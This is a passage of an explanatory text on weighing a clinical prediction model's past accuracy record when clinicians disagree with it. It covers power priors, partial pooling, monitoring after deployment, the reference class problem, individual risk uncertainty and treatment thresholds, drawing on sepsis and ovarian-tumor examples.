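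The 700 old disagreements had about as much influence as 45 local ones would have. Unlimited data from the same five hospitals would raise that only to about 48, because the sixth hospital could still differ from all of them. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, show the same limit in simulations of prediction at new centers. Spreading 200 patients over 40 centers instead of 5 reduced the average squared error from 5.90 to 5.21. The error could not have gone below 5, because the simulated variation between centers and between patients adds up to 5. They also cite a review of 50 multicenter studies of cardiovascular risk, 39 of which ignored which center each patient came from, so readers of those studies can't tell how much the results would vary at a new hospital.

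Five hospitals are too few to measure the spread well. A full Bayesian analysis puts a prior on the spread too, which usually widens the range for a new hospital. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on using old data, advises giving this prior the most attention because it largely controls how much the analysis borrows from the other hospitals.

Even a carefully estimated range can be wrong if the new hospital is unlike the old ones. The 11 results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model implied an AUC between 0.51 and 0.77 at a new site. When Wong and colleagues ran that version at their four health systems, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external results as low as 0.47. Different definitions of sepsis and ways of scoring may explain some of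 the discrepancy, but the range of 0.51 to 0.77 mostly reflected differences between the nine hospitals of a single study.

Sometimes a hospital can tell in advance which sites it resembles. In the site results that Patel and colleagues collected from that nine-hospital study, the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of patients) had the lowest AUCs, 0.54 and 0.56. The other seven had sepsis rates of 4% to 8% and AUCs of 0.60 to 0.72. The second version also did worse at the two health systems with more sepsis, so a referral hospital with many complex patients should expect the model to perform worse than its average across sites. *Bayesian Nonparametric Cross-Study Validation of Prediction Methods* (Trippa, Waldron and colleagues, 2015) describes a more formal method that groups studies with similar results and identifies those that fit no group, but it needs many more sites than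 most hospitals can find.

### A power prior for a single old record

One old record isn't enough to estimate how much hospitals differ. A power prior instead counts each old case as a fraction w of a new one, with w between 0 and 1. In the audit, the old record contributes θ⁸⁰(1 − θ)⁶⁰ to the calculation, where θ is the share of disagreements in which the model is right. The power prior raises this to the power w, giving θ⁸⁰ʷ(1 − θ)⁶⁰ʷ, so the 80 wins and 60 losses count as 80w wins and 60w losses. The old cases count in full at w = 1 and not at all at w = 0.

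If the audit is the old record and the sixth hospital's 16 wins and 24 losses are the new one, a flat starting prior gives a posterior of Beta(1 + 80w + 16, 1 + 60w + 24).

| Weight of old cases | They count as | Posterior | Mean | Probability that model is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cases | Beta(17,25) | 0.40 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 14 cases | Beta(25,31) | 0.45 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 28 cases | Beta(33,37) | 0.47 | 32% |
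| 0.4 | 56 cases | Beta(49,49) | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 140 cases | Beta(97,85) | 0.53 | 81% |

The model looks better than the clinicians when the old record gets full weight, but worse when it gets a weight of 0.2. They are tied at a weight of 0.4, where the model's lead of 20 cases in the old record counts as 8 and cancels its local deficit of 8.

The local result doesn't prove that the two hospitals differ. If the true share were the same at both, their results would still differ by at least 17 points about 6% of the time. Giving the old record full weight therefore means assuming that a fairly unusual gap arose by chance, but ignoring the record would treat 140 cases with the same model as irrelevant.

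### Choosing the weight and defending it

As with the starting prior, the hospital should choose the weight before it looks at the local results, since someone who has seen them could choose a weight that gives the conclusion they want. *Eliciting prior information from clinical trials via calibrated Bayes factor* (2024) recommends repeating the analysis with other weights, because the basic method gives no guidance on which one is right.

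Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions of new cases. For a proportion near one half, it is approximately

w = 1 / (1 + 4nδ²)

where n is the number of old cases and δ is the difference between the old and new settings in the true share. If the hospital expects no difference, w is 1. With the audit's 140 disagreements, an expected difference of 5 percentage points gives a weight of 0.42, and 10 points gives 0.15. A hospital can discuss whether its clinicians are likely to be 5 or 10 points better or worse against the model, whereas few people have an opinion about whether w should be 0.2 or 0.4.

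Under the formula, old cases also never count as more than 1 / (4δ²) new ones, however large n is. For a difference of 10 points, the limit is 25 new cases, whether the old record holds 140 disagreements or 14,000. In one of Reznik's examples, 1,000 old cases have a success rate of 30% and the current rate is 50%. The best weight is about 0.005, so the 1,000 old cases count as roughly five new ones. Giving them full weight would make the predictions far worse than ignoring them.

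The hospital could take δ from the spread among other hospitals. In the example with five hospitals, the standard deviation between them was 6.5 points. The difference between any two of them then has a standard deviation of √2 × 6.5 = 9.2 points, which gives a weight of 0.17. This supports a weight of about 0.2 and explains why the hierarchical model and the power prior gave nearly the same answer. Full weight would require evidence that these two hospitals are much more alike than hospitals usually are. The estimate favors the model only if the expected difference is below about 5 points.

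Reznik points out that a rough estimate of the difference is good enough for prediction, since doubling the best weight makes the predictions only slightly worse. The verdict needs a more precise estimate. Changing w from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the posterior mean by only about two points, but that is enough to cross one half and reverse the verdict. When a small change in weight does this, the hospital should report that the evidence doesn't settle which side is better and collect more local cases.

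Estimating the weight w from the data would add little objectivity here, because 40 local disagreements contain very little information about it. The normalized power prior, one of several methods for doing this that Chen and colleagues explain, treats w as another unknown with its own prior. The local result is less than twice as probable with a weight of 0.2 as with full weight, so the answer would still depend mostly on the prior for w. Reznik also cites proofs that this method discounts old data even when they match the new data perfectly.

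Another method in the tutorial mixes an informative prior with a vague one. Suppose the hospital gives a 50% probability that the old record applies in full and 50% that it doesn't apply at all. The local result is somewhat more probable if the old record doesn't apply, so the probability that it applies drops to 43%. The estimated share is then 46%, with a 41% probability that the model is better. This method is easy to explain to a committee, but it leaves out the most likely possibility, that the old record applies in part.

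If there are several old records, each can have its own weight, so a record from a similar hospital last year could count for more than one from a distant hospital ten years ago. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a version in which the weights differ by source but share a common distribution.

Some hospitals might prefer to keep only the 28 most recent old cases at full weight instead of all 140 at a weight of 0.2. Reznik shows that using all 140 at the lower weight gives better predictions if the old cases all come from the same setting, because the larger record has less random noise. If performance has been changing over time, the recent cases may be more informative, and the hospital could give each year its own weight.

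A low weight does not correct an old record that is biased in a known direction. At w = 0.2, the audit still pulls the estimate toward 57%. If the new hospital knows that its clinicians make half as many of the errors the model used to catch, it should adjust the old counts to 40 wins and 60 losses before discounting them.

### What a new version can inherit

A new version number can mean anything from a bug fix to a different model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic's sepsis model was a regression with fixed coefficients in version 1 and became a set of decision trees trained at each hospital in version 2. So two hospitals running version 2 aren't running quite the same model. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, warns that even a small update can change a model's behavior dramatically, and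 that users usually can't see why the model now gives a different answer for the same inputs.

A new version can be more accurate on average and still get some cases wrong that the old version got right. Hatherley describes a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 audit cases rises from 92.5% to 94%, with a compatibility score of 95%. The new version makes 15 fewer errors, but it is wrong about 46 patients whom the old version got right. Clinicians who had learned when to rely on the old version would not expect those errors.

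The hospital can reuse the old audit's cases to test a new version, but it needs to calculate a new score. If the clinicians recorded their answers before seeing the model's, those answers and the reference standard don't depend on the version. The hospital can run the new version on the stored data and sort the 1,000 cases into the four cells again, without asking anyone for another diagnosis. This works only if the developers didn't use the same patients to train or adjust the new version. Local training makes that overlap a real risk, because Epic recommends training on at least 35,000 of a hospital's own patient visits, according to Patel and colleagues. The hospital should set its audit cases aside before the training starts.

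If the old data are no longer available, the hospital can run both versions on new patients and count how often their answers differ, which requires no reference standard. Two versions that give the same yes-or-no answer in 98% of cases can't differ in accuracy by more than 2 points. But the model's lead in the audit was also 2 points, so it would disappear if the new version changed 20 of the 1,000 answers and all 20 had been right. An old record can therefore keep nearly all its weight only if almost no answers changed, or if the old lead was much larger than the share of answers that changed. Otherwise the hospital should give it a low weight and start a new record.

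Sometimes the old version can keep running for comparison. After the four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues switched to version 2, version 1 kept calculating scores in the background. Version 2 did better on the same patients at every site, which is much stronger evidence of improvement than a comparison with an old study's results.

### What to monitor, and when to audit again

Few hospitals can rely on anyone else to notice when a model's accuracy record is out of date. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. A study cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* found that only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after deployment.

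Each month, the hospital can run the easiest checks, which don't require a diagnosis: how many patients the model flags, how often each input is missing, and whether the average predicted risk has changed. A sudden change may mean that a laboratory has new equipment or that the ward has started admitting different patients. These checks can show that the old cases may no longer be exchangeable with the new ones, but not whether the model has become less accurate.

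Comparing predicted with observed totals takes longer, because the hospital has to wait for the outcomes. At EuroSCORE's figures from the start of the period, a hospital that does 500 heart operations a year would have 28 predicted deaths and about 20 actual ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. At the figures from the end, it would have 38 predicted deaths and 14 actual ones, though if the predictions were accurate, chance would rarely give fewer than 26. A hospital might therefore miss a moderate problem in any one year, so it should also keep a running total over several years.

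The comparison with clinicians takes the longest to check. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to keep filling in the four cells for a sample of cases after adoption. They treat a rise in shared errors, or a fall in the number of clinician errors that the model catches, as a warning. This can happen while the model's average accuracy improves, if its remaining errors are increasingly ones that clinicians also make. If the share of disagreements in which the model is right fell from 57% to 40%, a hospital would need about 66 new disagreements to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, even if it knew the old share exactly. To find that many, it would have to confirm the diagnoses of roughly 500 to 700 patients.

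The clinicians in this sample still have to answer before they see the model's prediction. It is harder to allow for treatments that prevent the predicted outcome, which Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call "confounding medical interventions". As a partial check, Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the new model went live and found no significant change. The alerts therefore probably hadn't altered how often patients met the definition of sepsis, though increases and decreases could have cancelled out.

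Amoei and colleagues require a new audit after any material version change or safety signal. The other ways in which a record goes out of date suggest a longer list of triggers:

- a new model version, or retraining on local data
- new equipment, software or charting rules that affect the model's inputs
- a new group of patients, such as those of a ward that has just opened
- a major change in treatment, or in who makes the decision the model is meant to support
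- predicted and observed totals that differ by more than a limit set in advance
- a serious injury or death in which a wrong prediction may have played a part

A new audit can build on the old record. After a change of equipment, for example, the hospital can give the old record a low weight and add new cases until any reasonable weight gives the same verdict. Amoei and colleagues also want named people to have the power to pause the model. Those people should decide beforehand which of these triggers would require a pause, since an audit can take months, during which the alerts would otherwise continue.

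## From the average record to the patient at hand

Even a current record from the right hospital is an average over many patients. Suppose the model in the 1,000-case audit warns of sepsis, and it flags a woman on dialysis whose nurse thinks the alert is wrong. The model was right in 80 of the 140 disagreements, but in only 6 of the 20 that involved dialysis patients. Starting from the flat prior, the whole record gives the model a 57% chance of being right in a disagreement. The dialysis patients alone give Beta(7,15), with a mean of 32% and a 95% range from 15% to 52%. Both calculations are correct, but the first favors the model and the second favors the nurse.

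### One patient, many reference classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of past cases someone uses to estimate a probability for a new case. The woman belongs to many such classes, including all audited patients, dialysis patients and women under 50, and the model may have a different record in each.

The natural answer is to use the group that fits her most closely. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, reviews two classic attempts to turn this into a rule. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics. One difficulty is that classes can't always be ranked from broad to narrow. Men who weigh over 80 kilograms and men with dark hair are both narrower groups than men in general, but neither is narrower than the other.

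Another difficulty is that the narrowest class contains only the person in question. A US court came close to using such a class when it estimated how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on eight trips. It knew only that he had carried 427.7 grams on the last trip, so it multiplied that by eight. A higher court set the sentence aside for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport, but nobody could say why that group was better than smugglers of every nationality, or smugglers at every airport.

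Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, proposed splitting a class by every factor that changes the probability and by no others. Under this rule, the hospital should treat dialysis patients separately if dialysis affects how often the model is right, and should ignore hair color. The rule is sensible, but 20 cases may be too few to show whether dialysis matters. If dialysis made no difference, there would be about a 1% chance that the model was right in six or fewer of 20 cases drawn at random from the 140 disagreements. That is fairly strong evidence that dialysis matters if the hospital decided in advance to check dialysis patients. But if it searched 20 unrelated groupings of the same size, it had about a 15% chance of finding at least one this bad by luck.

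Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can overcome the problem in some settings. They can use a very large number of facts about each case, which corresponds to putting it in a narrow class, and often still predict new cases well. With that many facts, older statistical methods tend to fit the quirks of their data. The argument may hold for the model's own task, estimating the risk of sepsis. It doesn't help the nurse decide whether to believe the model, because the record has only 20 disagreements about dialysis patients, however many facts the network uses.

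### What a probability means for one patient

It is tempting to blame the problem on the idea that a probability is a frequency, since a frequency needs a group. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every interpretation of probability informative enough to guide decisions has its own version of the problem:

- If a probability is a frequency, someone has to choose the group in which to count.
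- If it is a propensity, meaning a physical tendency to produce a result, its value depends on which features of the patient and her surroundings belong to the description.
- If it is a share of equally likely possibilities, it depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.
- If it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, it depends on which evidence goes in.

The remaining option is to treat a probability as a credence, or degree of belief. Some philosophers require only that a person's credences be consistent with each other. Someone could then be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they were 1% sure that it won't. This version needs no reference class, but it gives no reason to act on the number. A stricter version requires credences to match known frequencies, so we again have to choose which frequency to use.

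Hájek partly solves this problem by treating every probability as conditional. The model has a 57% chance of being right given only that the patient is in the audited population, and a 32% chance given that she is on dialysis. Both can be true, but the nurse still has to act on one number, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains.

Fuller, in *Epidemiologic Evidence*, examines what doctors mean when they tell a patient that she has a 3% risk of a heart attack in the next ten years. The figure comes from a group in which 3 of every 100 untreated people had a heart attack, and 2 of every 100 would have had one on statins. Doctors then speak of lowering "the patient's risk", as though it were a propensity inside her. Fuller objects that the body may work deterministically, in which case each person's propensity is either 0% or 100%. Even if people do have propensities between these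 extremes, a trial measures how often an outcome occurs in a group, not any one person's propensity.

Fuller would treat the 3% as how confident a doctor should be when the doctor knows only the group's record. This is like drawing a ball, without looking, from an urn in which 3 of the 100 balls are orange. The ball in the person's closed hand already has a color, and the 3% is how confident that person should be that it is orange.

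Replying to Fuller in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) points out that a patient comes from many urns at once. She may also have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and calling the 3% a credence doesn't settle which urn to use. Even with a separate record for each group, a doctor also needs to know how the factors interact, because two drugs that each help may cancel each other out or do harm when a patient takes both.

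Suppose the dialysis patient is under 50, and the model was right in 18 of 25 disagreements (72%) about patients that young. Its odds of being right are then 1.9 times as high for young patients as in the whole record. If the same factor applies among dialysis patients, the model's raw odds of 6 to 14 for them rise to about 0.83, or a 45% chance of being right. If youth makes no difference among dialysis patients, the chance stays at 30%, and we can't tell from the two separate records which assumption is correct.

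Fuller's partial answer is to let the doctor start from the group's figure and update it on other evidence about the patient. But an update needs a likelihood ratio, which also has to come from some group. He accepts that part of the problem remains unresolved. His account explains how two people with different information can reasonably hold credences of 57% and 32%, but Devanesan is right that it doesn't settle what someone with both records should believe.

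Devanesan thinks the solution is to model causes. A sepsis model might treat high creatinine, a waste product in the blood, as a sign that infection is damaging the kidneys. Dialysis patients have high creatinine whether or not they are infected, which would explain the false alarms. A hospital can test this explanation, even on a black-box model, by rerunning the model on the same patients with their creatinine changed to a typical value. If most of the false alarms disappear, the model's poor record probably has a cause that will also affect the next dialysis patient.

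### Partial pooling for a small group

The hospital can use partial pooling to get an estimate between 32% and 57%. This method starts from the whole record and adjusts the estimate using the subgroup's own cases. If the hospital uses a prior equivalent to 20 cases with a mean of 57%, it begins with 11.4 wins for the model and 8.6 losses. Adding the 6 wins and 14 losses among dialysis patients gives 17.4 wins in 40 cases, or 43.5%. The probability that the model is right more often than clinicians when they disagree about dialysis patients is then about 20%, compared with 4% from the subgroup alone.

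This calculation counts the dialysis patients twice, because they are also part of the whole record. Taking the prior from the other 120 disagreements, where the model was right in 74, raises the estimate to 46%. The correction is small here, but it would matter more for a subgroup that made up half of the record.

The more the hospital expects groups to differ, the fewer cases the prior is worth. For a prior worth m cases, the standard deviation of the true share between groups is √(0.57 × 0.43 / (m + 1)).

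| Prior is worth | Standard deviation between groups | Estimate for dialysis patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 20 points | 35.4% |
| 20 cases | 11 points | 43.5% |
| 50 cases | 7 points | 49.3% |
| 100 cases | 5 points | 52.5% |

The estimate crosses one half when the prior counts as much as about 57 cases. Someone who trusts the model over the nurse on this evidence must therefore expect groups to differ by less than about 6.5 points.

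The hospital could estimate the differences from its own record, as in the earlier example with five hospitals. Suppose it sorts the other 120 disagreements into six groups of 20, and the model wins 14, 11, 13, 10, 15 and 11 of them. With the dialysis patients included as a seventh group, the model's win rates have a variance of 224 squared percentage points. Luck accounts for about 122 of that, which leaves roughly 101 for real differences between groups. That is a standard deviation of 10 points and corresponds to a prior worth about 23 cases, so 20 looks like a good choice.

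Without the dialysis patients, however, the variance of the other six shares is only 97, less than the 118 expected from chance alone. Nearly all the evidence that groups differ therefore comes from the dialysis patients. A skeptic could call their result a fluke, and the hospital could not refute this with its own 140 disagreements.

The hospital needs evidence from somewhere else. A poor record among dialysis patients at a second hospital would help, and so would the creatinine test. If the hospital expected, before seeing any results, that the model would do badly on dialysis patients, it should also center the prior below 57%, because the groups are then no longer exchangeable. If it has no such evidence and noticed the dialysis patients only after searching through many groups, it should give the whole record more weight.

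### Counting only similar cases

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A reliabilist has to decide which cases count when measuring that tendency. Counting every possible input would make almost any AI system unreliable. A program that finds blood clots on lung scans would give a meaningless answer for a photograph of a dog, but that is no reason to distrust it on lung scans.

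Some reliabilists therefore propose measuring reliability over a limited range. The range should include inputs that resemble the actual one, allowing for plausible changes. It should cover only cases where the system gave the same kind of answer or missed that answer when it was correct. Success within the range must not be accidental, and training on similar cases is one sign that it isn't. Finally, nobody should choose the range by looking for where the system succeeds. A child who adds when asked to multiply will get 2 × 2 right, but that doesn't make adding a reliable way to multiply "for the number two".

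This proposal gives a reason to leave easy, healthy patients out of the record when a nurse wants to know about a difficult one. It also supports judging a flag only by past disagreements in which the model raised the flag. In the earlier example, the model was right in 45% of those.

But the proposal needs a measure of similarity, and different measures give different ranges. A 45-year-old on dialysis with a fever might be more similar to an 80-year-old on dialysis without a fever or to a feverish 45-year-old with healthy kidneys, depending on how much weight the measure gives to age, temperature and kidney function. The range also has to be large enough to estimate reliability and small enough to be relevant, the same trade-off the hospital started with. The proposal excludes some bad reference classes, but we can't use it to choose between 32% and 57%.

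### Correcting predictions across many patients

A more mathematical response uses the fact that hospitals make predictions about thousands of patients. If two sets of predictions differ widely for many patients, those patients form a reference class that can show which set is wrong.

Suppose the model gave the 100 patients in that example whom only it flagged an average risk of 70%, while clinicians gave them 20%. These averages are 50 points apart, so at least one must be wrong by 25 points or more, whatever the outcomes. 45 of the patients had the condition, so both are wrong by 25 points. The hospital can correct both figures to 45% for patients of this kind. If the model had given every one of these patients 70% and clinicians had given every one 20%, the correction would lower the average squared error of each set of predictions from 0.31 to 0.25.

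The hospital can repeat this for any large group in which one set of predictions is clearly higher than the other. Every correction reduces the squared error, which can't go below zero, so the process has to end. When it does, the two predictions are close for nearly every patient. Computer scientists call this procedure model reconciliation, and they have proved that it works however complicated the original models are. So nobody has to accept two equally well-supported models that give very different risks for a large share of patients.

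The proof is less helpful for the patient on dialysis. A hospital could need data on around 34,000 people to bring two fairly accurate models within 5 points of each other for 95% of patients, and she might be among the other 5%. Even if both models gave her a 45% risk, that would be the average for a group, and her own risk could differ from it. The hospital could check dialysis patients separately once it had enough of them, but it could never check a group that contained only her. So the procedure can make a hospital's predictions less arbitrary overall without establishing the right probability for any one person.

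It also requires a paired record in which clinicians gave probabilities, which few hospitals have.

### One patient, 59,400 models

A patient's risk figure can change a great deal with choices that clinicians never see. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured this for ovarian tumors in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. They used data on 1,122 women who had surgery in Leuven, Belgium, and set aside 100 as test patients. All their models used the same six facts, such as the patient's age and tumor size.

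They varied everything else in ways that different research teams might. They used 33 ways of building the model, 6 ways of defining or filling in the data, and training patients from one of 3 hospitals (in Leuven, Rome and Malmö), for 594 combinations. They trained each combination on 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models, and used every model to estimate the risk for each of the 100 women. To see whether more data would help, they repeated the exercise with larger training samples, drawn from synthetic data that imitated the real patients.

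The table gives averages over the 100 women. The spread is the width of the range containing the middle 95% of one woman's risk estimates. The last column gives the share of models whose estimates fell on the opposite side of the 10% threshold for surgery from the majority.

| What varied | Training patients | Spread for one woman | Models that disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random sample | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
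| Only the random sample | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 46 points | 12% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

More data almost eliminated the differences caused by random sampling but barely reduced those caused by the other choices. For one woman, the spread of predictions covered nearly the whole scale from 0% to 100% even with 10,000 training patients. The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row, so a hospital that looked only at average AUC would not have noticed these differences.

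Some of this spread comes from models that a careful hospital would reject. With 10,000 training patients and everything varied, the AUC of individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models were so badly calibrated that using them would have been worse than using no model. So the 39 points overstate the disagreement among good models. Estimates also tend to spread less widely for rare conditions, and this condition was common, with 37% of tumors malignant. On the other hand, all the models used the same six predictors. Real teams would choose different ones, which could widen the spread.

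Barreñada and colleagues still consider the use of such a model justified if decisions based on it lead to better results for patients overall, even though another equally useful model would give some of the same women very different risks. This seems right for a hospital choosing a policy, but a decision about one patient is different. If one model gives a woman a 12% risk and the hospital has a second model with an equally good record that gives her 6%, her doctor has a reason to order another test before recommending surgery.

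### How many similar patients a prediction rests on

The part of this uncertainty that comes from limited data is easier to measure. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, express it as a number of patients. The effective sample size answers this question: how many people exactly like this patient would researchers have to observe to know her risk as precisely as the model does? The formula is

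effective sample size = p(1 − p) / variance of the prediction

where p is the predicted risk. Suppose a model gives a 20% risk, and retraining it on other samples of patients would change that figure with a standard deviation of 4 points. The effective sample size is 0.16 / 0.0016 = 100. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be only 16.

To find the variance, developers can use the finished model to generate many artificial sets of outcomes, retrain the model on each set and see how much the patient's prediction changes. Thomassen and colleagues did this 200 times for each of five types of model, all trained on the same 23,034 US patients to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack.

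| Type of model | Median effective sample size | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (a regression that shrinks weak effects) | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost (decision trees built one after another) | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 4 | 1 |

All five models had an AUC of 0.82 or 0.83 on 17,796 patients from other countries. The random forest ranked patients about as well as the others, although its typical prediction rested on the equivalent of four people. So a low effective sample size for a whole model doesn't mean the model is bad at ranking. Effective sample size is more useful for comparing patients within one model, where a low value means a patient's combination of characteristics is far from the average in the training data.

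A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction either. The calculation assumes that the model has the right form, and a simple regression produces large values partly because it extends the pattern in typical patients smoothly to unusual ones. Some patients with very low risks had effective sample sizes above 23,034, more than the number of people in the data. Effective sample size also leaves out differences between hospitals and in how measurements are made, which caused much of the spread in the ovarian study.

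In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) prefer to give a range around the risk. They built the same kind of heart attack model with data from 40,830 patients and again with data from only 500. For one person, the model built from 500 patients gave a 24% risk of death, with a 95% range from about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only the 24% could not know that the data were also compatible with a fairly low risk or a very high one.

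The range matters less when a decision can't wait. If a doctor would treat anyone whose risk is above 10%, and the best estimate is 24%, treatment is the better choice whether the range is narrow or wide. But the best estimate should be the average over the range, which can differ from the single figure a model gives. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was at least 5%. The model's equation gave 5.1%, but averaging over the uncertainty gave 4.7%, which reversed the recommendation. If there is time, a wide range is a reason to get more information, because another test is more likely to change the decision.

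Doctors disagree about whether to tell patients how uncertain a prediction is. A 30% risk of death already expresses uncertainty, since nobody knows which 30 of 100 similar people will die, and adding a range around the 30% may confuse or frighten some patients. One member of a patient group consulted by Riley and colleagues called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients about the uncertainty, but accepted that some would rather not know. Thomassen and colleagues suggest telling a patient how many similar people a prediction is effectively based on, which might prompt her to ask whether any of them were women.

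### Signs that should change trust in one prediction

The most direct reason to trust a prediction more or less than the average is the model's record in the patient's subgroup, partially pooled with its whole record. Unusual inputs are another reason to trust a prediction less. A laboratory value may be missing or far outside the range in the training data, or the effective sample size for the patient may be very low. Riley and colleagues note that predictions are less certain for people with uncommon combinations of characteristics. Error is then more likely, but it could be in either direction, so a nurse who thinks a 40% risk is unreliable shouldn't assume that the true risk is lower. The hospital can find out how much unusual inputs matter by checking whether clinicians were right more often in past disagreements with the model when the inputs were unusual. Hospitals can see missing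 and extreme values themselves, but few could calculate an effective sample size, because they would need the retrained versions of the model from its developer.

The model's stated confidence is useful only if there is a record of how often the model was right at different levels of confidence. Suppose the model was at least 90% confident in 40 of the 140 disagreements and was right in 30 of them, while it was right in 50 of the other 100. High confidence then raises its chance of being right from 57% overall to 75%, or to 69% after partial pooling with a prior worth 20 cases. That is a real increase, but 69% is still far below the stated 90%. If the model had been right equally often at every level of confidence, the nurse should ignore its stated confidence.

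Stated risks can also be consistently too high or too low. Riley and colleagues show an outside test of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among patients given a 20% risk, the actual risk was between about 25% and 45%. A hospital with a similar result could read the model's 20% as roughly 35% for its own patients, after checking that the correction works on new data. A correction based on dialysis patients alone would be better in principle, but the range around the corrected figure would be much wider.

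These signs can overlap. If high creatinine leads the model to produce high-confidence but wrong flags for dialysis patients, a high-confidence flag should not restore any trust in this case. The nurse would need the model's record on high-confidence flags among dialysis patients, and the audit might contain only three or four of them. Until there are more, a cautious estimate would use the record for all dialysis patients and ignore the stated confidence. If she also knows something about the patient that was not in the model's input, she would need to consider it separately.

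### What a single outcome can show

Suppose the model gives the woman a 37% risk of sepsis, the nurse gives her 5%, and the test comes back negative. This doesn't prove the nurse right, though she may feel it does. If the model's figure is correct for patients like this one, 63 of every 100 will not have sepsis, so a negative test is the more likely result. Barreñada and colleagues make the same point about the best possible model, noting that two patients with identical data can have different outcomes without invalidating the prediction.

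The outcome is still weak evidence for the nurse's figure. A negative result had a probability of 95% on her figure and 63% on the model's, a ratio of 1.5 in her favor. Someone who initially thought either figure equally likely to be the better one should now give hers a 60% chance. A positive result would have been much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 7.4 in the model's favor. But it would not have proved the nurse's 5% wrong, since one in 20 patients at that risk has sepsis, and a single outcome can refute only a probability of 0% or 100%.

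Any other figure has to be tested on a group of patients. If the model gave ten similar patients a 37% risk, the nurse gave each of them 5%, and none had sepsis, the ratio would be about 61 to 1 in the nurse's favor. The test would be fair only if she and the hospital agreed beforehand on which patients count as similar.

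## Deciding when model and clinician disagree about one patient

Once a hospital has decided which past patients count as similar, it can check what happened when the model and the clinician disagreed about them. Suppose it has a paired record of 1,000 such patients, 200 of whom had the disease.

| Who flagged the patient | Had the disease | Did not have it | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
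| Both | 150 | 40 | 79% |
| Only the model | 26 | 56 | 32% |
| Only the clinician | 14 | 64 | 18% |
| Neither | 10 | 640 | 1.5% |

The model has the better record overall. It flagged 88% of the patients with the disease, against 82% for the clinician, raised slightly fewer false alarms, and was right in 90 of the 160 disagreements. But when only the model flags a patient, the probability of disease is 26/82, or 32%, so the clinician is more likely to be right. The model's better overall record is therefore not enough reason for a hospital to believe it in every disagreement.

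As in the earlier audit, the total combines patients whom only the model flagged with patients whom only the clinician flagged. Of the 90 cases where the model was right and the clinician was wrong, 64 were healthy patients whom only the clinician had flagged.

The clinician therefore needs the probability of disease given both opinions, which is in the last column of the table. Following whichever of the two has the better record can lead to a diagnosis that this probability doesn't support, and can also discard useful information from the other. In this record, a rule that diagnoses the disease only when both flag it would have been right about 910 patients, compared with 880 for the model alone and 860 for the clinician alone.

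These probabilities are uncertain, since each row of disagreements has only about 80 patients. With a flat prior, the 95% range is about 23% to 42% when only the model flags the patient and 11% to 28% when only the clinician does. The probabilities also apply only where about 20% of patients have the disease. For a ward with a different rate, the hospital can turn each row into a likelihood ratio. The model alone flagged 13% of patients with the disease and 7% of those without it, a ratio of 1.9. If 5% of the ward's patients have the disease, a patient flagged only by the model has a 9% probability of having it.

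### Treatment thresholds

Whether a 32% probability justifies treatment depends on the benefit B of treating a patient who has the disease and the harm H of treating one who doesn't. If a patient's probability of disease is p, treatment is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means p is above H / (B + H). If H is one ninth of B, the threshold is 10%, the same trade-off as in the ovarian tumor example.

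| Treatment threshold | Best rule for this record |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5% | Treat everyone |
| 1.5% to 18% | Treat if either one flags the patient |
| 18% to 32% | Treat if the model flags the patient |
| 32% to 79% | Treat only if both flag the patient |
| Above 79% | Treat no one without more evidence |

Always following the model's prediction is the best rule only for thresholds between 18% and 32%. At a threshold of 10%, this rule would leave 14 patients with the disease untreated even though the clinician had flagged them. At 50%, it would treat 82 patients whom only the model had flagged, and 56 of them would be healthy. Always following the clinician is never the best rule here, but the clinician's opinion still affects the right decision at most thresholds.

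Anyone disputing an alert should therefore specify which action is being considered. Beebe, the nurse who doubted a sepsis alert, was deciding whether to draw blood. Drawing blood carries a small risk, so a low probability of sepsis could justify it. A treatment that could seriously harm a patient who doesn't have sepsis would require a much higher probability.

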